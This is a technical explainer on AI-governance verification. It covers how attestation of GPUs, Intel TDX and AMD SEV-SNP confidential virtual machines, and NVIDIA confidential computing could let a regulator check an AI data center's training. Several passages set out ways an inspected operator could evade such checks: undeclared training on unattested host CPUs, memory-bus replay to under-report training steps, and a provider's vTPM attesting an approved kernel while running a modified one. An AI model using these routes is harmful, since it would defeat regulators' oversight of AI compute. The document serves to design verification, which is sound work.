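# Extending hardware attestation from AI accelerators to host CPUs and system memory

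## What accelerator attestation leaves out

Hardware attestation is a way to check a computer remotely. A chip signs a statement of its identity, its firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip) and the software it has loaded. A remote party checks the signature and compares the statement with what it expected. Cloud customers use attestation to confirm that their software runs unaltered on rented machines. Researchers in AI governance hope that a regulator, or the other party to a treaty, could use it for the harder job of checking what an AI data center computes without trusting the company or state that runs it.

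Most of this research concerns accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, usually NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). But each accelerator sits in a server with a host, made up of general-purpose processors (CPUs) and a large system memory, and the host can do part of the work of training a model. If attestation covers only the accelerators, the verifier (the party that checks the evidence) cannot check what the host does in any server that the operator (the party that owns or runs the data center) controls. Chipmakers now sell features that attest the CPU as well as the GPU, and the question is how much of the host's activity those features let the verifier check.

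### The server around the accelerator

The DGX B300, a typical recent server, has eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel Xeon CPUs, and 2 TB of system memory that the buyer can expand to 4 TB, according to NVIDIA. System memory is more plentiful than GPU memory but slower. For the older H200 GPU, *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives 141 GB of GPU memory at 4.8 TB per second, compared with 2 to 4 TB of host memory at about 200 GB per second.

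PCIe, the standard expansion bus, connects the CPUs to the GPUs, at 128 GB per second on the H200. NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect, links the GPUs to each other through switch chips and is far faster. NVIDIA lists the combined bandwidth of the two switches in the DGX B200, one generation before the B300, as 14.4 TB per second. Eight network cards connect the B300's GPUs to the rest of the cluster. They attach directly to the GPUs, so traffic between GPUs in different servers doesn't have to pass through host memory. Two more cards handle storage and management, and a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely.

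Larger systems spread the same parts over a rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes NVIDIA's NVL72, in which each tray holds two boards, each board carries one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs, and NVLink switches connect all 72 GPUs in the rack. Some of NVIDIA's designs also replace PCIe between the CPU and GPU with a version of NVLink. In the GH200, which pairs one Grace CPU with one GPU, that link runs at 900 GB per second, about seven times the bandwidth of PCIe. A faster link makes it practical to leave more of the work on the host.

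### One training step

Training a model means repeating one step many thousands of times. *10Cache* (2025) divides the step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data with its current parameters (its weights), and the software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The model learns from the batch only in the update, when a component called the optimizer changes the parameters.

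The most common optimizer is Adam. For every parameter θ with gradient g it keeps two running averages, m and v:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for having started at zero, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ are typically 0.9 and 0.999. The calculation is element-wise, as *GreedySnake* (2025) points out, so each parameter needs only its own gradient and two averages. Software can therefore split the update into chunks of any size and run them wherever the data is.

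Yuan and colleagues count at least 12 bytes per parameter in ordinary mixed-precision training: two for the weight, two for the gradient and eight for the optimizer's averages, m and v. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 840 GB, roughly the total memory of six H200s, not counting intermediate results. Two thirds of that is optimizer state, which the training step accesses only once.

Engineers therefore often move the optimizer to the host, a practice known as optimizer offloading. The best-known implementation is ZeRO-Offload, part of the DeepSpeed training library. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes how it works. The CPU copies the latest parameters from system memory to the GPU. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes, sending gradients back to system memory during the backward pass. The CPU then updates the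 parameters there. Yuan and colleagues explain that running Adam on the CPU slows training only slightly, because the update involves little arithmetic but a lot of data, and moving that data across PCIe and back would take longer than the arithmetic. *SuperOffload* (2025) reports that tuned code on a Grace CPU updated 8 billion parameters in 0.608 seconds.

Other systems offload more or less than this. Yuan and colleagues keep all lasting state in host memory, stream the weights through the GPU one layer at a time, and report training models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) offloads only a model's vocabulary table and its optimizer state, on a server with eight H100s. *OOM* (2026), which also tests offloaded training on H100s, includes the optimizer update and the return of the new weights in its step time, so the step continues after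 the GPUs finish their passes. All of this is fine-tuning or research-scale work, which Yuan and colleagues distinguish from trillion-parameter pretraining. Their results are evidence that offloading is ordinary and legitimate, but they don't show that the largest training runs depend on it.

A CPU can run the forward and backward passes, but a GPU does them orders of magnitude faster. For a large model, the host would realistically handle only the optimizer update and supporting jobs such as preparing data and launching programs on the GPU. These make up a tiny share of the arithmetic. By the usual rule of thumb, the two passes together take about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). A batch of a million tokens therefore requires about six million operations per parameter, compared with perhaps a dozen or two for the Adam optimizer. A verifier who counted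 only GPU operations would miss almost none of the arithmetic, but would have no evidence about the weights that came out of the step, because the host wrote them.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint. When hardware hashes a piece of software or configuration as it loads and records the result, that record is called a measurement.

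A computer starts in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force on the subject, give the example of code in read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which in turn measures the operating system's kernel. A common way to keep the record is a register that software can add to but cannot rewrite:

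new value = hash(old value, hash of the component just loaded)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a program that starts late cannot erase the record of one that started earlier. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, which runs first, so the verifier has to rely on the chip's manufacturer for that code.

The measurement then has to reach the verifier intact. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to certify a second key, which signs the report. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a valid signature alone shows only that some key signed the hash. So the verifier also needs a certificate chain, a series of signed documents that each certify the key below, leading from the chip's key to a root key held by the manufacturer. To stop the operator from replaying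 a report from when the machine was in order, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce, to tell whether the machine is running that software.

Birkholz and colleagues define the attester as the device that produces evidence, the verifier as the party that appraises it, and the relying party as the one that acts on the result. They also separate the party that vouches for the hardware from the party that supplies reference values, but for a GPU the manufacturer is both. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one company service that hosts the reference values, or "golden" measurements, and another that can appraise the evidence and return a signed result.

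A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the attestation sequence for Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200. The checking software generates a nonce and passes it to the GPU driver, which obtains a signed report of measurements from a processor on the GPU. The software then validates the GPU's certificate chain and the report's signature, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. As the developer reads NVIDIA's code, the report covers the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. "Driver" could be misleading here, since much of a GPU driver runs on the CPU. NVIDIA's guide to the reference values lists "driver microcode components loaded and executed by the GPU", which suggests that the driver measurement covers code that runs on the GPU.

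Other server components besides GPUs can also produce such evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for several generations of network cards and the newest NVLink switch, and an IETF wiki page on the company's reference values lists entries for network-card and switch firmware alongside those for GPUs. A verifier could in principle collect a report from every NVIDIA chip in a DGX B300, but none of those reports would describe the software running on the server's two Intel CPUs.

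### The governance boundary

The governance boundary is the set of processors and memory whose computation a verifier can check. When only the GPUs attest, host CPUs and system memory fall outside it.

An operator declares that a server is fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset, with the optimizer offloaded to the host. The verifier sends a nonce to each of the server's eight GPUs and receives eight valid reports. If the declaration is true, the host CPUs apply Adam to the gradients that the GPUs return. But the host program could also mix in gradients from an undeclared second dataset, or use idle CPU cores to train another, smaller model. The reports would contain the same measurements in each case, and only the nonces and signatures would differ. The operator can do this without forging a report or tampering with a chip, because the GPUs don't measure the host's software.

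Accelerator attestation on its own also leaves most of the GPU's computation unchecked. The GPU's share of a training run consists of small programs that software on the host selects and launches. A report on the driver microcode and the VBIOS shows that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but the GPU will then execute whatever the host sends it. Attesting the host could therefore bring the CPU's own work inside the attestation boundary and identify the program that controls what the GPU runs.

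A verifier who cares only about very large amounts of computation might accept some of this uncertainty, depending on how much a host can compute by itself, but a verifier who needs to confirm which model the operator trained, and on what data, cannot accept it.

### From metering chips to trusted execution environments

Governance researchers began with accelerators because they are physical objects that nobody can copy, few companies make them, and they are rare. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. CPUs are far too common to track them all. Petrie and Aarne build on work that includes Yonadav Shavit's May 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs by monitoring compute, and two January 2024 reports on governance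 mechanisms in AI chips, one from the Center for a New American Security and one from the RAND Corporation.

Many of these ideas need hardware that does not yet exist. Petrie and Aarne propose an auditable "guarantee processor" that would monitor the accelerator from inside a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that if chipmakers had to build it into the accelerator, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that on-chip metering of operations still needs research and development.

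Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are already on sale. A TEE is a region of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Early versions ran only small programs written for the purpose. Newer confidential virtual machines put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, so they can run ordinary software. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines on a server, cannot read what is inside. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPUs have a matching confidential-computing mode. O'Gara and colleagues had already defined hardware-enabled mechanisms to include components other than accelerators and existing features such as TEEs. Gloria Z adds that companies are deploying confidential virtual machines to sell private AI services, so a governance regime could use technology that others have already paid for. The cryptographic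 alternative, a mathematical proof that a given model produced a given output, slows the computation by several orders of magnitude.

Ansari criticizes policy proposals for invoking attestation and TEEs without examining what the engineering can deliver. The criticism is reasonable here because vendors built TEEs to protect a customer's data from the operator of the machine. In governance, the operator is the party under inspection, and it may have written the software inside the TEE and has the server in its own building.

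Gloria Z divides the checking of an operator's declarations into accuracy, adherence to the agreed policy, and completeness. Applying this division to the host, and adding the reliability of the hardware, raises three questions. What does attestation prove about the computation a host carried out, given that a measurement identifies the software that was loaded, not everything it then did? Does any relevant computation go unattested, on another processor or in a second virtual machine on the same processor? And can the verifier trust the evidence when the operator holds the hardware and the manufacturer holds the root keys?

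## How a confidential virtual machine isolates and measures host memory

A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on a physical server. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor decides which physical memory the guest gets and can read and change all of it. An operator who controls the hypervisor could let a verifier inspect a guest's software at startup, then alter the software or the model weights while the guest was running. A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading or changing the guest's memory.

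Much of the hypervisor's power comes from address translation. The guest's operating system keeps page tables that turn a program's addresses into guest physical addresses, which the guest treats as real memory. A second set of tables, normally controlled by the hypervisor, turns those into system physical addresses, the actual locations in the memory chips. The hypervisor can edit the second set to swap the memory that a running guest is using. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that encrypting the guest's memory doesn't prevent this, because the hypervisor only has to change which ciphertext the guest reads. Intel gives control of the second set of tables to trusted software. AMD leaves the tables with the hypervisor and has the processor check every translation against a separate record.

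### Intel TDX

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the design from Intel's public documents and source code. Its central component is the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The module runs in a CPU mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), from a range of system memory that the server's firmware reserves at startup.

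Two loaders install the TDX module in that memory. The processor authenticates the first, which is signed by Intel, and runs it in the processor's internal memory. The first loader then verifies and starts the second, which stays resident. The second loader checks the module's signature, version number and hash before installing it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that the CPU hardware, the loaders and the module each have a security version number, so a verifier can reject a server that runs a version with known flaws.

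The hypervisor still schedules trust domains and supplies their memory, but it must do so through the module. To make a request, it executes the SEAMCALL instruction, which switches the processor into SEAM mode and runs the module's code for that request. When a trust domain stops, for example because of an interrupt, control passes first to the module, which saves the CPU registers in encrypted memory before the hypervisor resumes.

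Data is unencrypted in the CPU's caches, and the memory controllers at the edge of the processor encrypt it on its way to the memory chips. The upper bits of each physical address hold a key identifier, which the controller uses to look up the encryption key. At boot, the server divides the identifiers into a shared range and a private range. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, four of the six identifier bits are reserved for TDX, so identifiers 0 to 3 are shared and 4 to 63 are private. Only the module and the trust domains can use private identifiers, and the processor raises an exception if any other software tries. For each new trust domain, the module has the processor generate a random key, which never leaves the encryption hardware, and bind it to an unused private identifier.

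Each trust domain has two tables for the final step of address translation. The TDX module manages the secure table, which covers private memory and is encrypted with the trust domain's key. The hypervisor manages the other, which covers memory that the trust domain chooses to share. Shared memory exists because disks, network cards and other devices cannot reach private memory, but TDX doesn't protect the contents of shared memory. The module also records the owner, type and size of every physical page, so the hypervisor cannot give one page to two trust domains.

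To build a trust domain, the hypervisor first gives the module pages for its control structures, and the module obtains the key. The hypervisor then selects the initial pages, which contain the virtual firmware that will start the guest's operating system. The module copies these pages into encrypted memory and measures them at the hypervisor's request. Finally, the hypervisor closes the launch measurement, and the trust domain can start.

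Cheng and colleagues describe the first version of TDX, which could not move a running trust domain to another server or run virtual machines inside one. Intel's specification of the TDX module (2026) now has chapters on migrating and partitioning trust domains. *AMD Memory Encryption*, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers AMD's counterpart to TDX.

### Launch and runtime measurements

The launch measurement, MRTD, is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. For each initial page, the module hashes a label and the page's guest physical address. It then splits the page's contents into 256-byte blocks, 16 per standard 4 KB page, and hashes each block with its address. Loading the same code at a different address therefore produces a different MRTD. Once the hypervisor closes the measurement, it cannot change while the trust domain exists.

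MRTD covers only the virtual firmware. For later software, TDX provides four runtime measurement registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], which start at zero. These are add-only registers, like those that record an ordinary computer's startup. If m is the new measurement and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes end to end, the rule for extending one is

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ m)

According to Cheng and colleagues, the firmware conventionally records its configuration data in RTMR[0]. It uses RTMR[1] for the operating system's kernel, the boot parameters and the initial RAM disk, a small file system with the first programs that the kernel runs. RTMR[2] is for the operating system's applications, and Intel reserved RTMR[3].

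A toy hash makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let the measurements be numbers from 0 to 99, and let the hash of old value r joined with measurement m be the last two digits of 7r + 3m + 5. Suppose that the approved kernel has measurement 42 and the approved RAM disk has measurement 17. A two-stage boot then gives:

- Start: r = 0
- After the kernel: 7 × 0 + 3 × 42 + 5 = 131, so r = 31
- After the RAM disk: 7 × 31 + 3 × 17 + 5 = 273, so r = 73

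The verifier does the same calculation from its reference values to get the expected result, 73. Loading the two components in the opposite order would give 23. A modified kernel with measurement 43 would give 34 after the first stage and 94 after the second.

By then the modified kernel is running and can extend the register again. With the toy function, it could use a false measurement of 70 to return the register to 73, since 7 × 94 + 3 × 70 + 5 = 873. SHA-384 prevents this because nobody can feasibly find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

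The TDX module computes MRTD, but the guest's own software supplies the measurements in the RTMRs. A verifier therefore has to start with MRTD. If it recognizes the firmware measured there, it can trust the firmware's measurement of the kernel, and if it recognizes the kernel, it can trust what the kernel measured next. A kernel it doesn't recognize could load a training program and record the hash of something else in RTMR[2].

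Hashing an entire disk at every boot would be slow, so many systems measure a summary of it instead. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a TDX system that uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over all the blocks of a file system. Changing any block would change the hash at the top of the tree, so measuring that hash covers the whole disk. The kernel checks each block against the tree as it reads it. The system also uses RTMR[3] to measure the configuration of its management agent.

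### From a local report to a signed quote

Software in the trust domain obtains evidence by calling the TDX module and supplying 64 bytes of its own data, such as the verifier's nonce. The module passes the measurements and this data to the CPU, which adds version information about the TDX components and returns a report. The CPU protects the report with a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum that only a holder of the key can create or check. That key never leaves the CPU, so a remote verifier cannot check the report.

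SGX, Intel's older TEE, converts the report into a form that a remote party can check. SGX isolates part of a single program in a region called an enclave. Intel supplies a quoting enclave that runs on the same server, outside the trust domain. This enclave uses a special CPU instruction to check the report's MAC and, if it is valid, signs the report with an attestation key. The signed report is called a quote. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with a key that belongs to the server, which Intel certified when the operator registered the machine. IBM describes the same procedure for TDX on its own cloud.

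TDX therefore relies on SGX for its remote evidence, even though SGX does not help isolate the trust domain. Cheng and colleagues note that the operator has to enable both TDX and SGX in the server's firmware settings. A flaw in the quoting enclave could let someone forge quotes for trust domains that never existed.

The verifier checks the nonce, certificates and measurements as it would for a GPU. It also confirms that Intel has not revoked any key and that the version numbers are recent enough. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists further fields that identify the trust domain's owner and the owner's configuration.

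A nonce shows that the quote is new, but the operator could still forward the verifier's request from an unapproved machine to an approved one and pass back the answer. To prevent this, the trust domain generates a key pair for its network connection and puts the nonce and a hash of the public key into its 64 bytes of the quote. A verifier that connects using that key has reached the machine that the quote describes, provided the private key has not left the trust domain.

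Cloud customers usually respond to a valid quote by releasing a secret. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype in which a key server releases the decryption key for an AI model only after the virtual machine has attested. In governance, the operator already has the model and the data, so the verifier generally has no secret to withhold and can only accept or reject the evidence.

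### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016, giving each virtual machine its own memory key, and in 2017 added encryption of the CPU registers that the processor saves when a guest stops. A malicious hypervisor could still swap memory pages or restore old ones. AMD (2020) described Secure Nested Paging (SNP) to address this. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, the first processors to support SNP, AMD's third-generation EPYC line, began shipping in early 2021. A verifier must require SNP because evidence from an earlier version gives little assurance that the hypervisor hasn't changed the guest's memory.

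The AMD Secure Processor handles much of what the TDX module and the quoting enclave handle on Intel processors. It is a small Arm microcontroller that sits on the same chip as the main CPU cores, runs its own firmware, and starts before they do. It generates a random memory key for each guest and loads the key into the memory controller. It also builds and measures the guest and signs the attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot read its internal state. Each entry in the guest's page tables has a bit, called the C-bit, that marks the page as private or shared. The guest sets this bit, and the hypervisor cannot override it.

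AMD processors record who owns each page of memory in the reverse map table. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, so it takes up about 8 GB on a server with 2 TB of memory. Each entry gives the page's owner and the guest physical address at which the page should appear. When a guest accesses private memory, the processor translates the address using the hypervisor's tables, looks up the resulting page in the reverse map table, and raises a fault if the owner or the address doesn't match. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a guest.

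The table alone would not stop the hypervisor from assigning a second page to the same guest address and switching between the two. AMD therefore requires the guest to validate, or accept, each page. The hypervisor assigns a page with an instruction that always clears the page's "validated" bit, and only the guest can set the bit. Asad and colleagues describe an attack in which a guest has validated page X at address A and stored a secret there. The hypervisor assigns page Y to the same address and edits its tables to point to Y. When the guest next reads A, the owner and address match, but the bit on Y is clear, so the processor raises an exception. Because the guest had already validated A, the exception indicates that somebody changed the page, and the guest should shut down.

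This works only if the guest never validates the same address twice. A careless guest that validated Y would let the hypervisor alternate between X and Y from then on. Singh's AMD slides, *SEV SNP*, therefore attribute the security of SNP to both hardware and guest software. A cloud customer has every reason to run a careful guest, but an operator under inspection could write a kernel that validates whatever the hypervisor offers or marks its pages as shared. The verifier therefore needs to know both that SNP is on and that the guest is running a kernel it recognizes.

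SNP also divides a guest into four privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most powerful, to VMPL3. The reverse map table stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. A small security program can run at VMPL0 in memory that even a compromised guest operating system cannot read or change.

### AMD's launch digest and report

AMD's launch measurement works by repeated extension, much like Intel's runtime registers. For each page that the hypervisor submits, the secure processor computes

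D_new = SHA-384(D_old ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ guest address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

The SEV-SNP launch digest includes each memory page's type and permissions because the same bytes could do different things as program code and as saved CPU state. In direct boot, a common setup, the digest covers the virtual firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk, kernel command line and initial CPU state, so it can cover more than TDX's MRTD. But the secure processor fixes the digest at launch, and SNP has no hardware registers like TDX's RTMRs for measuring programs that load afterward.

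The guest's owner can also sign the expected digest in advance. The secure processor then aborts the launch if the actual digest differs, and puts a hash of the owner's key in later reports. A regulator that held the signing key could therefore approve guest images itself. The operator could still launch a guest without the signature, but that guest would be easy to spot because its reports would lack the hash of the regulator's key.

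The guest requests a report over an encrypted channel to the secure processor, supplying 64 bytes of data as in TDX. The report contains the launch digest, firmware versions, and settings that the verifier should check, such as whether debugging is off. The secure processor signs the report directly, without a separate enclave.

The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the chip derives from its current firmware versions and a secret that AMD fuses into it during manufacturing. Each chip has a different VCEK, and the key changes with the firmware, so a chip running old firmware cannot sign as though it had been updated. AMD certifies the VCEK through an intermediate key and a root key. The scheme depends on the fused secret staying secret, but researchers have extracted these secrets from first-generation SNP chips.

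Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using. AMD can issue them a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate contains no chip identifier, as an alternative to the VCEK. The guest can choose which key signs its report, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as giving equivalent assurance, which is right for a customer who only wants to know that the hardware is genuine. But a verifier that has to match reports to an inventory of declared servers should insist on the VCEK.

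### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can mean any of three guarantees. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the guest can read its data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data without detection. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written to that address. An older value can be genuine guest data, so a check that catches altered data may still accept it.

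Confidentiality matters less directly to a verifier in AI governance than to a cloud customer, because most of the secrets in the guest are the operator's own. The verifier still needs the guest's keys to stay secret, because an operator that could read the private key of the attested network connection could answer the verifier from another machine.

Both systems keep memory confidential by encrypting it with AES, in modes that mix the memory address into the calculation, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses but identically each time it is written to the same address. On older AMD systems, a hypervisor could infer something about the data by watching the ciphertext for repeats. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the attestation report shows whether this feature is on. On TDX, software outside SEAM mode that tries to read private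 memory gets only zeros.

TDX has two modes for protecting memory integrity, both of which work on 64-byte lines. In logical integrity mode, the memory controller stores an extra "owner" bit for each line. It sets the bit when a trust domain or the TDX module writes to the line, and clears it when anything else does. If a trust domain then reads a line whose bit is clear, the module shuts the trust domain down. This catches a hypervisor or device that overwrites private memory through the memory controller, but not someone with physical access to the memory chips, who could change the data and the bit together.

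Cryptographic integrity mode keeps the owner bit and adds a 28-bit MAC to each line. The controller computes the MAC from the ciphertext, the address-dependent input to the encryption, the owner bit and a secret key, and checks it on every read. An attacker who altered the ciphertext and guessed the MAC would succeed about once in 268 million attempts, and a failed attempt would normally end the trust domain. This mode detects both physical changes to memory and stray bit flips. SEV-SNP relies on the reverse map table and has no equivalent, so it doesn't reliably detect data altered in the memory chips.

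Neither system guarantees freshness. SEV-SNP prevents replay, the substitution of an old copy of memory, when the attacker is the hypervisor, which cannot write to a private page or swap it without causing a fault. But AMD's paper limits the design to "software-based integrity attacks" and puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, as do Singh's slides. The same limit applies when Asad and colleagues write that a guest reading private memory sees "never stale data" and that SNP detects replay, and when Cheng and colleagues include replay among the attacks that SNP prevents.

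The processor consults the reverse map table when it translates an address. A device wired between the processor and the memory chips doesn't request a translation, so this check doesn't stop it. Such a device could record the ciphertext at some address, wait for the guest to overwrite it, and return the recorded version at the next read. The old ciphertext would decrypt correctly because the key and the address have not changed.

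TDX's cryptographic mode doesn't solve this, because the old ciphertext has a matching old MAC. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that TDX has no defense against physical attacks that roll memory back. Hardware researchers treat this as a known property of the design. *SecDDR* (2022), for example, models TDX as having encryption and integrity protection but no replay protection, and *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) makes the same point about the encryption mode that both companies use.

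To guarantee freshness, the processor must store some information about the latest write. *Secure Scattered Memory* says early SGX did this with a 64-bit version number for every 64-byte block and a tree of checks over the version numbers. Without compression, the version numbers alone would take 256 GB on a server with 2 TB of memory, and each memory access could require several more accesses to check the tree. *SecScale* (2024) explains that Intel gave up replay protection for speed and scale when it brought SGX to large servers.

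A cloud customer can reasonably accept this, since its main worry is a compromised hypervisor, but an operator under inspection has physical access to the memory. If an attested program counts training steps and reports the total to the verifier, an operator who could roll back the counter in memory would make the program report too few steps, and every measurement would still match. The attack would take skill, because the operator would have to find the right address and act when the processor was reading from memory rather than from its cache. But researchers have already built devices that attack current TEEs through the memory bus.

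| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at launch | Virtual firmware (MRTD) | Initial memory and CPU state; with direct boot, also the kernel, RAM disk and command line |
| Measured later | Kernel and applications, if guest software records them in the RTMRs | Nothing in hardware |
| Who signs | Intel's SGX quoting enclave, with a key certified through Intel | The secure processor, with a VCEK or VLEK certified by AMD |
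| What is encrypted | Private memory, saved registers and control structures | Private memory and saved registers |
| Integrity against the hypervisor | Yes, in both modes | Yes, if the guest follows the validation rule |
| Integrity against physical changes | In cryptographic mode only, and not against replay | No |
| Freshness | Against software only | Against software only |

Neither system guarantees availability. The hypervisor can stop a guest at any time, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that a host can throttle a guest's access to AMD's secure processor. An operator can therefore always withhold a report, so a governance agreement would need a rule for missing reports.

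### When the cloud provider signs

The signatures described so far come from keys that Intel or AMD certifies. On a rented machine, part of the evidence may come from the cloud provider instead. Many operating systems are designed to use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software extends in the same way as an RTMR. The chip also holds a key that signs the registers' contents. A virtual machine has no chip of its own, so the provider usually supplies a software version, or vTPM.

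On Google's SEV-SNP machines, the report from AMD's secure processor covers the hardware and firmware environment. Evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a vTPM that Google manages. A verifier can check the firmware on AMD's authority, but for the kernel it has to rely on Google. On Google's TDX machines the RTMRs record the rest of the boot chain, so the evidence for the kernel is in the hardware quote. (Google Cloud names the TDX module as the signer, which skips over the quoting enclave.)

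For most customers, this adds a modest dependence on a company they already pay to run their machines. But if the cloud provider is the operator under inspection, its software TPM (vTPM) would be signing evidence about the provider's own conduct. The provider could run a modified kernel and have the vTPM report the measurements of an approved one, and the AMD report would still be genuine.

SNP's privilege levels offer a way around this. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes a vTPM that runs inside the guest at VMPL0, where neither the hypervisor nor the guest's operating system can tamper with it. The launch digest covers the vTPM's code, so AMD's signature does too. The verifier checks the AMD report to identify the vTPM, then relies on the vTPM for measurements of software that loads later. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses the privilege levels to run a similar layer that sits between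 the guest and the hypervisor and provides secure boot and other services. Microsoft writes the layer's code, so a verifier inspecting Microsoft would have to review that code, or have someone else do so, before accepting its hash as a reference value.

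## How a GPU is joined to a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects data only while it stays in the CPU and the guest's private memory. When a training program offloads its optimizer to the CPU, every step moves gradients and weights between that memory and the GPU over a PCIe link that the operator can probe. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode encrypts this traffic and blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA has published an overview of the mode but few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs many of them for the H100 by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls made by the closed ones, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

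### Why the GPU starts outside

Devices usually move data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing system memory without involving the CPU cores. The hypervisor chooses which devices to attach to a guest, so if DMA were unrestricted, it could attach a malicious device and copy the guest's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a device's request has to pass the IOMMU, the unit that checks memory requests from devices. Under TDX or SEV-SNP, the request can then reach only the pages the guest has marked as shared.

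Disks and network cards can work within this limit because the guest can encrypt a file or message before handing it over. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs the plaintext. According to Red Hat, a GPU can be brought inside the CPU's protected environment only if it supports confidential computing, has the mode switched on, has a secure link to the CPU, and is attested before use.

The mode requires a TEE on the CPU. The GPU's driver runs in the guest, where it configures the GPU and holds the keys that encrypt the link. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read those keys from memory or rewrite the driver. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the CVM as part of the GPU's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

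Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. On AMD, they recommend SNP but don't require it, though a verifier should. Their list of CPUs omits NVIDIA's Grace, the host CPU in an NVL72 rack.

### How the GPU starts

The operator turns on the GPU's confidential computing mode with a setting stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect only when the GPU resets. A developer version of the mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on, and those counters could reveal what the GPU is doing. A GPU in developer mode fails NVIDIA's attestation check.

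Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that comes next. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts commands and data from the guest, and erases memory that the guest has freed. On a Hopper GPU, the sequence runs as follows:

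1. Code in the FSP's read-only memory checks the FSP's firmware and starts it. On boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks the firmware too.
2. The driver in the guest copies two firmware images for the GSP into unprotected system memory. It then sends the FSP the address of the first image, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first image into the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and runs the code.
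4. That code copies the second, larger image into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.

The operator controls the memory that holds these images in step 2, but can't substitute its own firmware without NVIDIA's signing key. The "driver" measurement in a GPU's attestation report covers code that runs on the GPU because NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which loads it at each start.

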